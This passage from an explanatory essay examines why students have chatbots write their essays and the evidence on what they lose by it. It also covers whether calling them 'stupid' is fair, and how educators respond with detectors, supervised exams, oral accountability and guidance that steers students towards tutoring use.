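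Students report similar pressure. Maitraye Das, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Fortune that students feared AI would stunt their critical thinking but kept using it because "the cost of not using it felt higher to them". Middlebury students estimated that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and Contractor and Reyes found that groups that used it more gave higher estimates. The researchers could not tell whether these beliefs about classmates lead students to use AI or result from using it.

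The pressure to delegate may come partly from overestimating how many other students do it. A student who defended a largely AI-written assignment to a professor by saying "Everyone is doing it" was probably wrong. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a survey of 95,513 students at twenty American universities, which estimated that about one in ten of those who use AI had submitted AI-generated content knowing it might not be allowed. Among daily users, the figure was 26%. Students hide some of what they do, but both figures are far below 100%.

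The risk of being caught is a reason not to delegate, but a fairly weak one. In an experiment at a British university, also cited by Cetemen and Ozdenoren, examiners missed 94% of the AI-written exam answers. Delegating puts Ruth 3 units ahead, so with a 6% chance of detection, she would write her essay herself only if the punishment were worse than losing 50 units. But the risk adds up. A student who delegates 30 essays, each with a separate 6% chance of detection, has an 84% chance of being flagged at least once. Even so, a flag is not proof, and a present-biased student gives little weight to a punishment that may come next year.

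### What writing will be worth

If chatbots will do most of the writing in graduates' jobs, essay practice may be worth much less than it used to be. One student in the Python course planned to have AI find solutions because "in the workforce, I will just be using AI anyway". But employers surveyed in 2026 generally put communication ahead of AI skills. *Employers ranked AI tool skills last of 8 in a Gallup survey* (Lin, 2026) describes a Gallup and Lumina survey of 2,500 people who make hiring decisions, in which communication came first of eight skills, at 83%, and skill with AI tools came last. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes another survey, in which employers rated the importance of critical thinking and communication at 4.3 out of 5 and AI literacy at 3.5.

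Communication includes speaking, so these figures may overstate the demand for writing. Iowa State University's *What Employers Want* cites a survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers that asked about writing separately. In that survey, 77.1% of American employers looked for written communication skills on a CV. Only problem-solving and teamwork ranked higher.

Employers may rank AI skills low because they expect everyone to have them, or because they can teach them quickly. *Job hunting?* (Turner, 2026) reports that employers expect new hires to use AI, but think people with strong critical-thinking skills are better able to keep up as it changes. This weakens the case for having chatbots write essays as job training, since pasting in an essay question takes little skill and gives no practice in judging the answer.

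Professional writers give the doubters more support. In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026), some of them thought skills such as generating ideas were less worth maintaining. A technical writer in the space industry had AI proofread, check facts and even draft the initial structure of a document. Structuring an argument is one of the main things an essay is supposed to teach. But this writer had learned to do it before he gave the task to AI, so he can presumably tell when the AI has done it badly, while a student who has never structured an argument may not be able to.

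Being able to write well unaided could even become more valuable if fewer people can do it. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that recruiters valued high-quality letters by human writers more once they learned that applicants were using chatbots. A student benefits from this only if she can show that the writing is hers. NACE's *The High-Impact Skills College Students Should Showcase on Their Resumes* (2026) describes recruiting as increasingly based on skills instead of grades and subject, and advises students to prepare examples to discuss in interviews. An essay she wrote herself would be one such example.

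These surveys all record what employers say they want, which may differ from what they pay for. They also describe the jobs of 2026, while a student choosing now has about forty years of work ahead. Evidence from graduates would be better, but the class of 2026 was the first to have tools like ChatGPT for almost all of a four-year degree. Graduates' performance at work also has other causes. In Times Higher Education's *Employers fear graduates lack adaptability as AI reshapes work* (2026), 35% of 144 British employers rated graduates below expectations at adapting to work, but 31% said the same of recruits straight from school or college, who had written no university essays.

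## The dispute over the word "stupid"

*Stuck in a Spiral* (Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues, 2026) reports that computing students interviewed for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (Hou and colleagues, 2025) called themselves "stupid", "foolish" and "lazy" for relying on chatbots. Professors and commentators use such words too. Someone who calls a student stupid for having a chatbot write her essay may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

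| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| She lacks intelligence | Students who delegate had lower scores on ability tests before they first used a chatbot |
| The choice defeats her own aims | She wants the learning more than the free evening, and gives it up anyway |
| The habit makes her less able | The more she delegates, the worse she does on unaided tests |
| The choice is morally wrong | She breaks a rule she accepted, deceives someone or harms other people |

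### Testing the four claims

Almost no evidence suggests that students who delegate their essays to chatbots lack intelligence. In the Chinese county that Strömberg and colleagues studied, about 80% of pupils used AI, far too many for low ability to explain, and the strongest third lost the most. Misjudging one's own learning isn't a sign of low intelligence either, since Harvard physics students did it.

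Whether delegating defeats a student's own aims depends on the student. In the worked example, it defeats the aims of Owen, who abandons his plan on the night, and Dina, who thinks she will learn almost as much by reading the chatbot's essay, but Ruth gets what she wants. Real students vary in the same way. Some students in the Python course broke rules they had written for themselves, while Roy Lee went to Columbia to find a co-founder and had no interest in the essays. No survey has recorded students' aims and expectations in enough detail to show how many resemble Owen, Dina or Ruth.

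A student who has a chatbot write her essay on carbon capture ends up less able than if she had written it herself, even if she has lost no ability she had the week before. The exam results from Turkey and Barcaui's surprise test support the claim that students learn less this way. The evidence that they lose abilities they already had is much weaker. The falling exam scores in China come closest, but monthly exams test recent material, so pupils could have fallen behind just by not learning it. The New York University student who felt unable to work without ChatGPT did describe such a loss, but in an anonymous post.

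Facts can settle only part of the moral claim. Serrano's students at Brown had signed an honour code, so those who used ChatGPT on the midterm broke a promise. Many other courses have no rule about AI, but a student in one may still deceive the marker by presenting the chatbot's prose as her own, and may push honest classmates down the ranking. She can do this cleverly and profit from it, so "stupid" is a poor word for what is wrong with it.

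### Who uses the word, and of what

In his best-known remark, Serrano told Inside Higher Ed that a society would decline and fail if many of "our best young minds" thought cheating was acceptable, and added, "We cannot choose to become idiots", The Next Web reports. He can hardly have meant that the students lacked intelligence, since he had just called them the best young minds.

In an interview with Gioino, he used the word for something else. If workers simply press a button to have AI do their jobs, he said, humanity will have "chosen to become idiots", because "We stop thinking." This is a prediction about lost ability, and one course in mathematical economics can provide little evidence for it. The distinction is easily lost when others quote him. A photo caption in *Cognitive surrender*, Carapezza's (2026) report for the Boston broadcaster GBH, puts the remark about idiots next to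 Serrano's fears about reliance on AI and doesn't mention cheating. Someone who read only the caption could take the remark as a verdict on everyone who uses a chatbot.

Serrano also asked his class why they were at a university if they refused to learn, and whether they thought they needed a Brown degree to press a button. A student could answer that she came for the degree. Serrano told Gioino that this is naive, because employers will eventually notice if Brown keeps producing "mediocre students who refuse to learn". His argument is stronger for students as a group than for any one of them. A student who graduates this year may well have a job before Brown's reputation suffers, and her own essays will hardly affect it. She may therefore be right about her own interests even if she is harming other graduates.

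In *Student AI use* (2026), Joseph Reagle, who teaches at Northeastern University, uses "stupidly" to describe a way of cheating. He required his students to share the edit histories of their drafts and their chatbot conversations, and he sorts what they did into stupid, sneaky and skilful uses. Students cheat stupidly when they copy and paste, and some fall for a "poison pill", a trap in the assignment that exposes anyone who pastes it into a chatbot. They cheat sneakily when they retype the text by hand or use software to disguise it. Skilful uses include asking for criticism of a draft or for help understanding a source. Reagle also finds it "definitely concerning" when students get a thesis, sources and an outline from a chatbot and then do the writing themselves, much as Wendy did.

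The sneaky student probably learns about as little as the careless one, so the careless one's method is stupid mainly because it is easy to catch, which defeats her aim of getting away with it. Reagle makes a broader claim about ability, writing that he fears AI will "enfeeble many" students. Edit histories can show how students wrote their essays, but not what they could do without help.

In their FAQ for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and Hauptmann, 2025), the MIT researchers answer "No!" to the question of whether chatbots are making people "dumber", and ask journalists not to use "stupid", "dumb" or "brain rot" about the study. They explain that the paper doesn't use those words. A better reason is that they did not test anyone's general ability before and after, so the experiment cannot show that anyone became less intelligent. They also object to "harm" and "impact negatively", which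 is harder to defend because they warned in the paper that learning skills were likely to decline.

Researchers at Wonkhe were surprised by how seriously many students were thinking about AI. One philosophy student argued that people go to university to learn, and that they cross a line when they use AI "to produce evidence of learning". A game design student preferred to learn each skill from the ground up, in order to be able to choose later whether to use AI and to catch its mistakes. These students have clearly thought about the choice, but they may not be typical, and students who reason well about delegating their work may still delegate it.

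Students also criticise one another. When a classmate suggested asking AI to list the rooms in a house, an architecture student replied, "Why don't you just use your brain?" A year later she still thought about the exchange, because she didn't want using her own brain to stop being her first thought.

### Weakness of will and missing concepts

Philosophers call it "weakness of will" when someone knows the better course but doesn't take it. In *Why some of the smartest people can be so very stupid* (2021), the philosopher Sacha Golob gives the example of Tom, who wants to get fit but leaves his running shoes unused. The usual remedy for weakness of will is willpower, but Golob thinks stupidity is a very different problem.

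Owen has much in common with Tom, and so do some of the 19 American computing students whom Hamilton and colleagues interviewed in 2025. One said, "I know that I shouldn't do this", and described doing it repeatedly. Another would use AI, feel ashamed and resolve to stop, then use it again because an assignment was due. Several compared their use to addiction, a word the interviewers had not introduced.

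A student shows weakness of will only if she believes *at the time* that doing the work herself would be better, and is able to do it. Later regret isn't enough. By Thursday night, Owen may have persuaded himself that this particular essay doesn't matter. In that case he has dropped his plan too easily, but he isn't acting against his current judgement. One of the computing students claimed to have "no other choice" but to use AI. If that was literally true, more willpower would not have helped.

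In *A New Theory of Stupidity*, Golob counts a person as stupid if she uses a concept that gets in the way of her goal, and uses it because she has no better concept or only a weak grasp of one. His main example is Douglas Haig, who commanded the British forces on the Western Front in the First World War. Another general supposedly remarked that Haig saw trench warfare as "mobile operations at the halt", meaning that he thought of it as cavalry warfare in which nothing happened to be moving.

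Golob doesn't insist that this is accurate history. If it is, Haig was stupid in this sense even if he was intelligent and hardworking. If he had understood the trenches but been too lazy to rethink his methods, Golob would call him negligent. The distinction matters because an army can remedy negligence by replacing a lazy general with an energetic one, but a cleverer general with the same training might have made the same mistake as Haig.

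Of the three students, only Dina might fit this account. She may expect to learn from the chatbot's essay because she has never distinguished following an argument from being able to make it. Her idea of learning would then defeat her own goal. But if she understands the distinction and has just misjudged how much she will remember, she has made an ordinary error, which Golob does not count as stupidity.

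A teacher could find out by explaining the distinction and asking Dina to estimate again. Some students might not change their estimates. Bjork and Bjork similarly describe people who heard that mixing works better for most learners but still believed blocked practice was better for them. Those people knew the right idea but did not apply it to themselves, which looks more like bias than a missing concept.

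Ruth is neither weak-willed nor stupid in Golob's sense, because she does what she judges best and it serves her goals. People who call her stupid are usually assuming that learning is a goal no student can lack. Serrano's question about why his students were at university depends on the same assumption. Golob points out that blanket judgements of stupidity typically depend on an assumption of this kind, and he takes no position on whether any goals are compulsory. Someone who thinks Ruth *ought* to care about learning needs an argument for that other than a low score on an unaided test.

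Golob blames traditions more than individuals, because people inherit most of their concepts. Dina spent years in schools that treated a good essay as proof of learning, and before chatbots, a good essay was reasonable evidence of it. Golob's definition also applies to groups. A university that wants to know what its students have learned would be stupid in his sense if it kept relying on unsupervised essays because nobody there had rethought what they show. Mowshowitz also directs the charge at the institution, but his complaint is that many of the assignments were worthless to begin with.

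### The case for blunt language

Students who delegate their essays can lose something real, and words softer than "stupid" may hide that loss. "AI-assisted" could describe both a student who asked for an objection to her argument and one who pasted in the whole essay. The psychologist Albert Bandura listed euphemism as a form of moral disengagement, his term for the ways people silence their own moral objections. *How peer behavior shapes academic misconduct* (Yang and Hong, 2026) gives the example of students who call plagiarism "collaborative referencing".

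Yang and Hong surveyed 418 undergraduates at a university in Shandong, China. Students who more readily excused wrongdoing expected to feel less shame about cheating, and those who expected less shame reported more misconduct. In *Guilt, Shame and Academic Misconduct*, Curtis (2023) asked 459 students, most of them Australian, how likely they were to commit each of eight kinds of misconduct, how guilty they would feel if they got away with it, and how ashamed they would be if a teacher caught them. Similarly, the more guilt or shame they expected, the less they intended to cheat.

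These results fit the idea that shame deters cheating, but honest students may simply expect to feel worse about cheating. Both studies surveyed students only once, and neither tested whether blunt criticism makes anyone more honest. None of Curtis's eight examples involved a chatbot. He also found that students who tend to withdraw from people when ashamed were more inclined to cheat, after accounting for how much guilt and shame they expected. He suggests that they count on escaping the feeling.

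There is experimental evidence that words about the person can work better than words about the act. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, asked 768 adults in Japan to toss a coin ten times at home and report the number of heads. They paid for each head reported, so participants could earn more by lying.

| Warning | Average number of heads reported |
|---|---|
| None | 5.33 |
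| "Don't cheat" | 5.22 |
| "Don't be a cheater" | 4.86 |

An honest group should average about five. Only the warning against being a cheater clearly lowered the reported number, and the difference from "Don't cheat" was small, at 0.22 standard deviations. The study repeated an American experiment from 2013. FORRT's *When cheating would make you a cheater*, an entry in a replication database, lists two successful repeats.

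Moral reminders don't always reduce cheating. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) combined results from 19 laboratories and found that people given a moral reminder before a chance to cheat claimed to have solved slightly more problems than people given a neutral one, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Even the coin-toss result gives little support to calling students stupid. The participants heard the warning before they acted, so they could avoid becoming cheaters by reporting honestly. A student who is called stupid after handing in an essay can no longer change what she did. "Stupid" may also sound like a fixed trait, whereas a person can decide not to be a cheater. Guo and colleagues mention a related problem with labels, that asking children to "be helpers" can backfire after a setback.

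### The case against it

"Stupid" is inaccurate for students who know what they are giving up, or who have few good options. Wang, Tran and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 23 college students for *Everyone's using it but no one is allowed to talk about it* and found that deadlines, exams and grading led them to use AI even when they thought it undermined their learning. In Wonkhe's survey, 46% of students worried that not using AI did or would put them at a competitive disadvantage. A researcher quoted in University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use* says students are in "a truly impossible situation", because they feel they need AI to keep up while people around them suggest that using it is bad. Some students do manage without AI, so "impossible" is too strong, but pressure can make delegation a reasonable choice for a student who would rather learn.

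Harsh words may also hurt students who are using AI to learn. One student interviewed by Hamilton and colleagues switched tabs when his professor walked behind him, although he was asking ChatGPT to summarise or explain a text. Another felt bad even when he asked only for an example problem. Marshall writes in *Shame and fear won't fix students' AI use* that, in Wonkhe's research, the emotional burden was heaviest for the students trying hardest to follow unclear rules, not for those who used AI most. An insult aimed at students like Lee may therefore mostly upset students unlike him.

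Hamilton and colleagues conclude that shame affects whether students hide their AI use more than whether they use AI. Their interviewees closed tabs and dimmed their screens but kept using it. All 19 were regular users, so the study can show that shame often fails to stop students, but it would have missed anyone who had stopped out of shame. For the same reason, it doesn't contradict Curtis, whose survey included students who had no intention of cheating.

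Shame may push some students towards chatbots. One interviewee was embarrassed about needing help and felt her professor knew she was struggling, so she avoided his office hours and used AI instead. A professor who called students stupid would probably make her less willing to ask for help.

Students who fear contempt also have a reason to hide their AI use. Du and He's survey of 1,346 university students, *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026), found that those who saw more stigma around AI were more afraid of others' judgement, and that this fear went with a stronger intention to conceal their use. In *AI shaming is not AI literacy* (2026), Saravi objects to public messages that call AI users "losers" or imply that they are stupid. She cites a study at King's Business School in London in which 74% of students failed to declare their AI use when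 required to. Shame may explain only part of that figure. Students may also misunderstand the rules, forget to declare their use or hide it because they know it is forbidden, according to a post by Loughborough University.

Psychologists often distinguish guilt, which concerns what a person did, from shame, which concerns what sort of person she is. The review in *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept* explains that guilt seems more likely to lead to change because an action is easier to correct than a whole character. By that reasoning, "You learned very little from this essay" should work better than "You are stupid", and is just as blunt about the loss. The coin-toss experiment supports the opposite conclusion, but it tested a warning before the act, and reporting coin tosses honestly takes much less effort than writing an essay.

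The three invented students would probably respond differently to the same criticism. Dina needs to find out how little she remembers, and she won't learn that from an insult. Owen already thinks he should have written the essay, so criticism may only add to his shame. Ruth can reply that she got what she wanted, unless her critic can show that the essay is worth more than she thinks or that she has wronged someone.

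No experiment described here tested how calling students stupid affects their use of AI. Researchers could randomly assign students to hear criticism of people who have AI write their essays, criticism of the practice itself, or only the results of unaided tests, and then compare how much the groups delegate to AI, what they disclose and how much they learn. Until then, claims that harsh words persuade students to stop, or lead them to hide their AI use, will rest mostly on interviews, surveys and experiments about other kinds of dishonesty.

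## How educators describe the problem and what they do about it

Educators have described the problem of chatbot-written essays in four main ways, with a different remedy for each. For example, teachers who see it as cheating will try to catch the students who do it, while those who blame the assignment will change what they assign.

### Four descriptions of the problem

Serrano sees the problem as misconduct, because his students at Brown had promised not to use notes or AI on the midterm. Teachers who share his view want to detect cheating, punish it, and supervise exams to make it harder. But a teacher can rarely prove that a chatbot wrote an essay, so punishment falls mostly on careless students and sometimes on innocent ones. Writing for CoSN, an American association for school technology staff, the education researchers Chris Mah and Hillary Walker add that schools already punish black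 and brown boys disproportionately. They fear that poorly funded schools will just ban AI while richer ones teach students to use it well.

William Hubbard, who chaired the University of Chicago Law School's committee on AI, thinks students who take shortcuts mainly hurt themselves. He says shortcuts are useful in a law firm, but in education "the whole point is to do things the hard way", according to Yisu (2026) in *AI × LEARNING*, a digest for staff at Duke Kunshan University. From autumn 2026 the school is trying out a ban on electronic devices in core first-year classes, and it requires students to discuss every substantial research paper aloud. It also teaches them to use AI in its legal clinics. The main problem with Hubbard's view is that the hard way doesn't always teach the most. Middlebury students with access to AI learned more in the same time, and a teacher who bans chatbots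 to stop them writing students' essays also stops students from using them as tutors.

Dickinson and Marshall (2026), who wrote about Wonkhe's research, blame the way universities assess students. Universities have long treated a finished piece of writing as a sign of learning, but students can now have a chatbot produce the writing and learn nothing from it. One student gave a chatbot the assignment brief and the marking criteria, had it work out a structure that would satisfy them, and then filled it in. Dickinson and Marshall argue that the more precisely teachers describe good work, the more easily a machine can produce it. They want universities to test understanding directly. However, some students who face the same assessment still write every word themselves, so assessment can't be the whole explanation.

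Other educators blame the conditions in which students work. Wang, Tran and Hiniker point to deadlines and grading. Wonkhe points to a weak sense of belonging, though HEPI's survey found the opposite pattern. Unclear rules may also be to blame. HKU Common Core's *False Positives and Real Anxiety* (2025), a summary of interviews with 58 students and 12 teachers, reports that one class banned the writing aid Grammarly while AI-generated essays went undetected in another. Dickinson and Marshall describe a student who avoided AI transcription in a dissertation because the supervisor didn't know whether it was allowed. The work was described as publishable but missed a distinction. Dickinson and Marshall call this a penalty for caution, although nobody knows whether transcription would have raised the mark.

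The remedies here are clear rules, quicker feedback and better support. Serrano's midterm suggests these may not be enough, since his students had a clear rule and unlimited time. But they still had grades to worry about, and some were anxious after the shooting.

These remedies can also work against each other. A supervised exam makes cheating harder, but it adds pressure, which is one of the reasons students give for using AI.

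### What students and teachers count as cheating

Teachers and students need to agree on what cheating is before teachers can punish it fairly. In *Beyond CheatBots*, Mah, Walker and colleagues explored this with 12 high-school students and 16 writing teachers in the San Francisco Bay Area, showing them requests that four imaginary students had made to ChatGPT while writing an essay against school uniforms.

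| Imaginary student | Request to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| A | Two possible first sentences |
| B | An outline containing only headings and subheadings |
| C | Corrections to a paragraph the student has written |
| D | Counterarguments to the student's position |

The participants discussed the requests in pairs, and each then ranked the four students by how much they had learned and how much they had cheated. Mah and Walker report in their CoSN article that about half of the participants thought Student A had learned the most, and about a third chose Student B. Nearly half of the teachers ranked Student A first for learning, while the other half ranked the same student first for cheating.

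The groups differed most over Student D. Nearly half of the high-school students thought D had cheated the most, but none of the teachers did. Asking for counterarguments is a standard example of using a chatbot as a tutor, so some students may be avoiding one of the more useful things a chatbot can do because they think it is dishonest.

Participants disagreed partly over whether it is worse to borrow ideas or words. One teacher thought that students could learn by answering a counterargument, but that copying it into the essay as if they had thought of it was "cheaty". Participants also compared ChatGPT with help that schools already accept. A teacher pointed out that fifth-grade teachers commonly hand out starter lists of arguments and counterarguments, and saw no difference if AI supplied the list.

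The study was small and didn't measure what students learn from each request. Ranking also meant that someone had to come first for cheating, even if the participant thought nobody had cheated. All four requests leave the student with most of the writing, so people would probably agree more about a chatbot that wrote the whole essay. But even then, some students see nothing to hide. An article from the International Center for Academic Integrity mentions a sociology student who proudly told classmates that she had earned straight As for the first time because ChatGPT wrote her final papers.

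Mah and Walker advise teachers to say what each assignment is meant to teach. An outline from a chatbot may be reasonable help with a long research report, but it defeats the purpose if students are supposed to learn to organise an argument. Some of the teachers they work with now use the ranking exercise in class.

### What detectors can establish

The best-known evidence that detection fails is a British test published in 2024, in which markers who had no warning about AI-written exam scripts missed 94% of them. Software has since become much better at detecting AI writing, but teachers still can't use it to find out what a student learned.

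Contractor and Reyes let one group of students use AI for their first essay, then had everyone write a second essay a week later without help. They could check a recent detector, Pangram 4, against records of what students had asked ChatGPT to do.

| Essays | Share of text that Pangram flagged as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| First essay, students who only delegated | 85.7% |
| First essay, students who both delegated and used ChatGPT as a tutor | 57.3% |
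| First essay, students who only used it as a tutor | 21.3% |
| First essay, students forbidden to use AI | 6.6% |
| Second essay, the same students who had been forbidden to use AI | 0.3% |

The last row is the best guide to false alarms because those students wrote under supervision with no resources. The 6.6% in the row above may include secret AI use, false alarms, and students who happen to write like a chatbot. The figure fell almost to zero when students had no browser, so secret use probably explains more of it than false alarms do.

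The detector would probably do worse in an ordinary course. Very few of these students only delegated the work to AI, and those allowed to use AI had no reason to retype the text or disguise it with software.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when a university checks every essay. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest essays, a student who wrote 30 of them would have about a 9% chance of being flagged at least once. HKU Common Core reports that some of the students interviewed had been punished for work they wrote entirely themselves.

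A correct flag is also a poor guide to whether a student learned anything. The students who mixed delegation with tutoring had more than half of their text flagged, but they scored 0.58 SD above the students without AI on that day's test. A week later they were still slightly ahead, though with only about 20 students, this difference could be chance.

### Supervised exams and the long essay

When students write under supervision, teachers don't have to work out afterwards who wrote the work. Princeton, whose students had sat exams unwatched under an honour code for more than a century, voted in 2026 to have exams proctored. Proctoring should prevent most of what Serrano says happened on his midterm, but it does nothing about essays students write at home, unless exams replace them.

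Replacing long essays with timed exams would give students less practice at finding sources, changing their minds about them and rebuilding an argument when a paragraph doesn't work. In a three-hour exam, a student writing about carbon capture can show that she understands the main obstacles, but she has little time to discover that her first idea was wrong. The students in Wonkhe's focus groups described timed, closed-book exams as tests of memory rather than understanding.

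In *Giving University Exams in the Age of Chatbots* (2026), a lecturer describes letting students bring any resources they wanted to an exam about open-source software. The lecturer tried the questions on several chatbots beforehand, then let students decide whether to use one.

Universities can also keep the essay and add a conversation about it, as the University of Chicago Law School is doing. A student who had a chatbot write her essay could still prepare by studying the text, but she would then have to learn some of its content. These conversations would take a lot of staff time. Speaking with each of Serrano's 86 students for 15 minutes would take 21.5 hours, not including the time needed to read the essays. Yisu sees small classes as Duke Kunshan's advantage here, but many public universities don't have them.

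### Accountability moments

Wonkhe uses the term "accountability moment" for a known future occasion on which a student must show understanding in person. Dickinson and Marshall introduce the idea with two students from the same focus group who both used AI for assessed work. The maths student still did the assignments because an exam on similar material was a few months away. The computing student, whose module had no exam, said this kind of thinking didn't affect her.

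Maths and computing students may differ in more than how they are assessed, so it is better to compare how one biomedical science student uses a chatbot for different assessments in the same subject. Before an exam, the student has the chatbot explain the material, argues with it, and then has it ask questions until the student can manage alone. For coursework, the student just wants help getting it finished.

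This is only what students say they do. There is some experimental support, since telling people in advance about a memory test partly made up for what they forgot when they offloaded information. But most long-term AI users among the Chinese pupils still rushed through their homework despite monthly closed-book exams, so a future test isn't enough by itself.

One possible reason is that the test comes too late. Owen, the invented student who abandons his plan on Thursday night, gives little weight to an exam in June. He might write the essay if he had to discuss it on Friday morning. Another possibility is that pupils don't connect the homework they skip now with the marks they lose months later. If so, teachers would need to explain the connection as well as set the test.

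The focus groups suggested gentler versions of the idea, such as several low-stakes attempts, practice that doesn't count, and conversations in place of presentations. These would help students like the one who told Wonkhe that social anxiety and depression made presenting harder on some days. A computing student proposed assessing people through ordinary conversation without telling them it counted. That might calm their nerves, but students can't prepare differently for an assessment they don't know about.

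Dickinson and Marshall also report that students who take oral exams tend to be more confident about their careers, but they don't show that the exams cause the confidence. Courses with oral exams may be smaller or better taught, or may attract students who were already confident.

### Brown's advice on punishment

Brown's committee on generative AI published its report in July 2026, after Serrano's exams. About three-quarters of the faculty it surveyed worried about AI-enabled cheating, but the committee advised them to "de-emphasize punishment", Yisu reports. Serrano called the university's response "meek".

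Littman, the committee's co-chair, said in the interview with Brown University that it was very difficult to hold students to an unstated standard when more than half of the syllabuses didn't mention AI. Partly for this reason, the committee wanted Brown to publish clearer guidelines immediately. It also wanted the panel that hears cheating cases to consider any written rules on AI, including rules for a single assignment. Changes to the academic codes are to come later, followed by standards shared with other universities.

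In August, a successor committee published sample statements for teachers to put in their syllabuses. They range from a complete ban on AI tools to statements for courses that study them. Francis Doyle, Brown's provost, said that teachers have "full agency" to set their own policies. A student may therefore still face a different rule in every course, but she will be able to read each one in the syllabus.

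Littman's argument is a good one for courses that have no rule, but Serrano's midterm had a clear one, and a better syllabus probably would not have changed the result. But a harsher university would still have needed evidence against each student, and a student could have copied even ChatGPT's odd proof from a friend. Brown also still hears cheating cases. Moving the final to a classroom dealt with the problem in Serrano's course and required no finding of guilt.

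### Steering students towards tutoring use

Teachers who don't want to ban chatbots can try to change how students use them. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments on this, four of which tested either advice or requirements.

In *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) report a laboratory experiment with 572 students that tested advice on using ChatGPT. According to the plan they published beforehand, *AI in the Classroom* (2024), students would read about the invented language Esperanto for 15 minutes, then spend about 20 minutes on practice questions. One group could browse the web, another could use ChatGPT, and a third could use ChatGPT with written guidance to ask for examples and follow-up explanations instead of just looking for answers. Everyone then took a test without help.

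Contractor and Reyes report that AI access had no overall effect on test scores, and that guidance made students paste fewer practice questions into ChatGPT but didn't raise their scores. Franco and colleagues had predicted that the guided group would do best and that students with ChatGPT but no guidance would do worst, but neither happened. Students who pasted more questions got through more practice but did worse on the test. This may reflect the kind of student who pastes rather than the effect of pasting, which would explain why discouraging it didn't raise scores.

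The plan also gave students a reason to paste, because they would earn £7 for getting at least 20 practice questions right, as well as £1 for each correct test answer. Homework that counts towards a grade creates a similar conflict. The guidance seems to have helped women with high marks the most, as the researchers had predicted, while some effects on men and on students with lower marks were negative. Advice could therefore widen the gap between students.

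In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) got a better result from advice in a real course. He built a chatbot for econometrics students at a university in Chile and ran two experiments in the second semester of 2025. Before the midterm, he sent a random third of the students three emails encouraging them to use it. The emails raised the share who used it by 11 percentage points but hardly changed their midterm scores.

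Before the final, he sent a newly chosen half of the students three emails about *how* to use the chatbot. According to J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, the emails suggested having it act as a tutor, explain things step by step before giving an answer, set practice questions and help find mistakes in the student's reasoning. Students sent the emails scored 0.22 SD higher on the final, and their pass rate was about 13 points above the comparison group's 65%. Among business students, whose exam had two parts, the gain came from the open questions, not the multiple-choice ones.

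The emails also raised chatbot use by 11 points, so the advice may have worked partly by getting more students to use it. But the first set of emails had raised use by the same amount without raising scores, which suggests that the advice itself mattered. The comparison is imperfect because students had more at stake in the final. Advice on how to learn is also most likely to work on people who already need to learn something, and these students were studying for an exam they would sit without AI and had no essay they could ask the chatbot to write.

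In *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026) required some students to follow a routine with a chatbot rather than just advising them. Undergraduates at Michigan Technological University with no background in construction studied slides on the subject, then reviewed the material with the slides alone, with a chatbot they could use freely, or with the same chatbot and five set prompts. Students given the prompts used them to ask for a short explanation of each topic, its key points, a real example, a concept that students often confuse with it, and the most important misconception about it.

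| Review method | Open questions (out of 18) | Multiple choice (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Slides | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| Chatbot, used freely | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| Chatbot with five set prompts | 12.4 | 6.5 |

The differences on the multiple-choice questions could be due to chance, but the gain on the open questions was large. Hou and colleagues attribute it to students processing the material more deeply. But the prompts had the chatbot pick out the key points and supply the example, so the students may just have read more useful explanations. The test came straight after the review, and the analysis left out 24 of the 119 people recruited, 12 of those 24 from the slides group. Hou and colleagues say all groups had the same review time but later mention differences in time spent, so some of the gain may come from studying longer.

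Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, had pupils do more of the work themselves by taking notes. More than 400 pupils at seven English secondary schools studied two short history passages, according to Schools Week's *Note taking is still king but can AI help kids understand context*. They read one with a chatbot's help and took notes on the other, either with or without the chatbot. Three days later they took a test on both. Contractor and Reyes calculate that requiring notes alongside the chatbot raised scores by 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations compared with using the chatbot alone.

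| Experiment | How students were steered | Gain over the same AI tool without steering |
|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues | Written advice | None found |
| Gallegos | Three emails of advice | 0.22 SD |
| Hou and colleagues | Five required prompts | 0.78 SD |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Required note-taking | 0.13 to 0.14 SD |

The Hou figure is much larger than the others, but it comes from the smallest of the four experiments, which tested participants immediately. The note-taking result is smaller but easier to believe, because it comes from a larger group tested after a delay.

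### Whether telling students is enough

None of these four experiments tested a warning that students learn less when a chatbot does the work. The closest evidence is that the parents who read about the Turkish pupils' poor exam results became more pessimistic about AI but would still pay as much for a chatbot subscription.

Many students would learn nothing new from such a warning. When Contractor and Reyes asked how AI affects learning in college, 43% of the students who gave a usable answer mentioned shortcuts or cheating, and 40% mentioned explanations and tutoring. A warning might still help someone like Dina, who accepts the general point but thinks she is an exception. The warning would be more convincing if it came with her own result on an unaided test.

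Advice on how to use a chatbot changes students' behaviour even when the task stays the same. It reduced pasting in the laboratory, and in Chile it raised the share of students who reported using the chatbot mainly as a tutor by 10 percentage points. But it improved scores in only one of the two experiments.

Changing the task or the tool has worked somewhat better. Set prompts and required notes both raised scores, and students using the Turkish tutor scored higher than those using the standard chatbot. In the programming experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, students asked for solutions less often when they could not copy and paste. The exception is a study by Bassner and colleagues, cited by Contractor and Reyes, in which students learned about as much with ChatGPT as with an AI tutor designed to guide them.

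In all these experiments, the researchers chose the tool and the students had no graded essay to hand in. A student at home can close the tutor that withholds answers and open a chatbot that will write the whole essay. Teachers can't easily control which one she uses, but they can require her to write part of the essay in class or discuss it afterwards.
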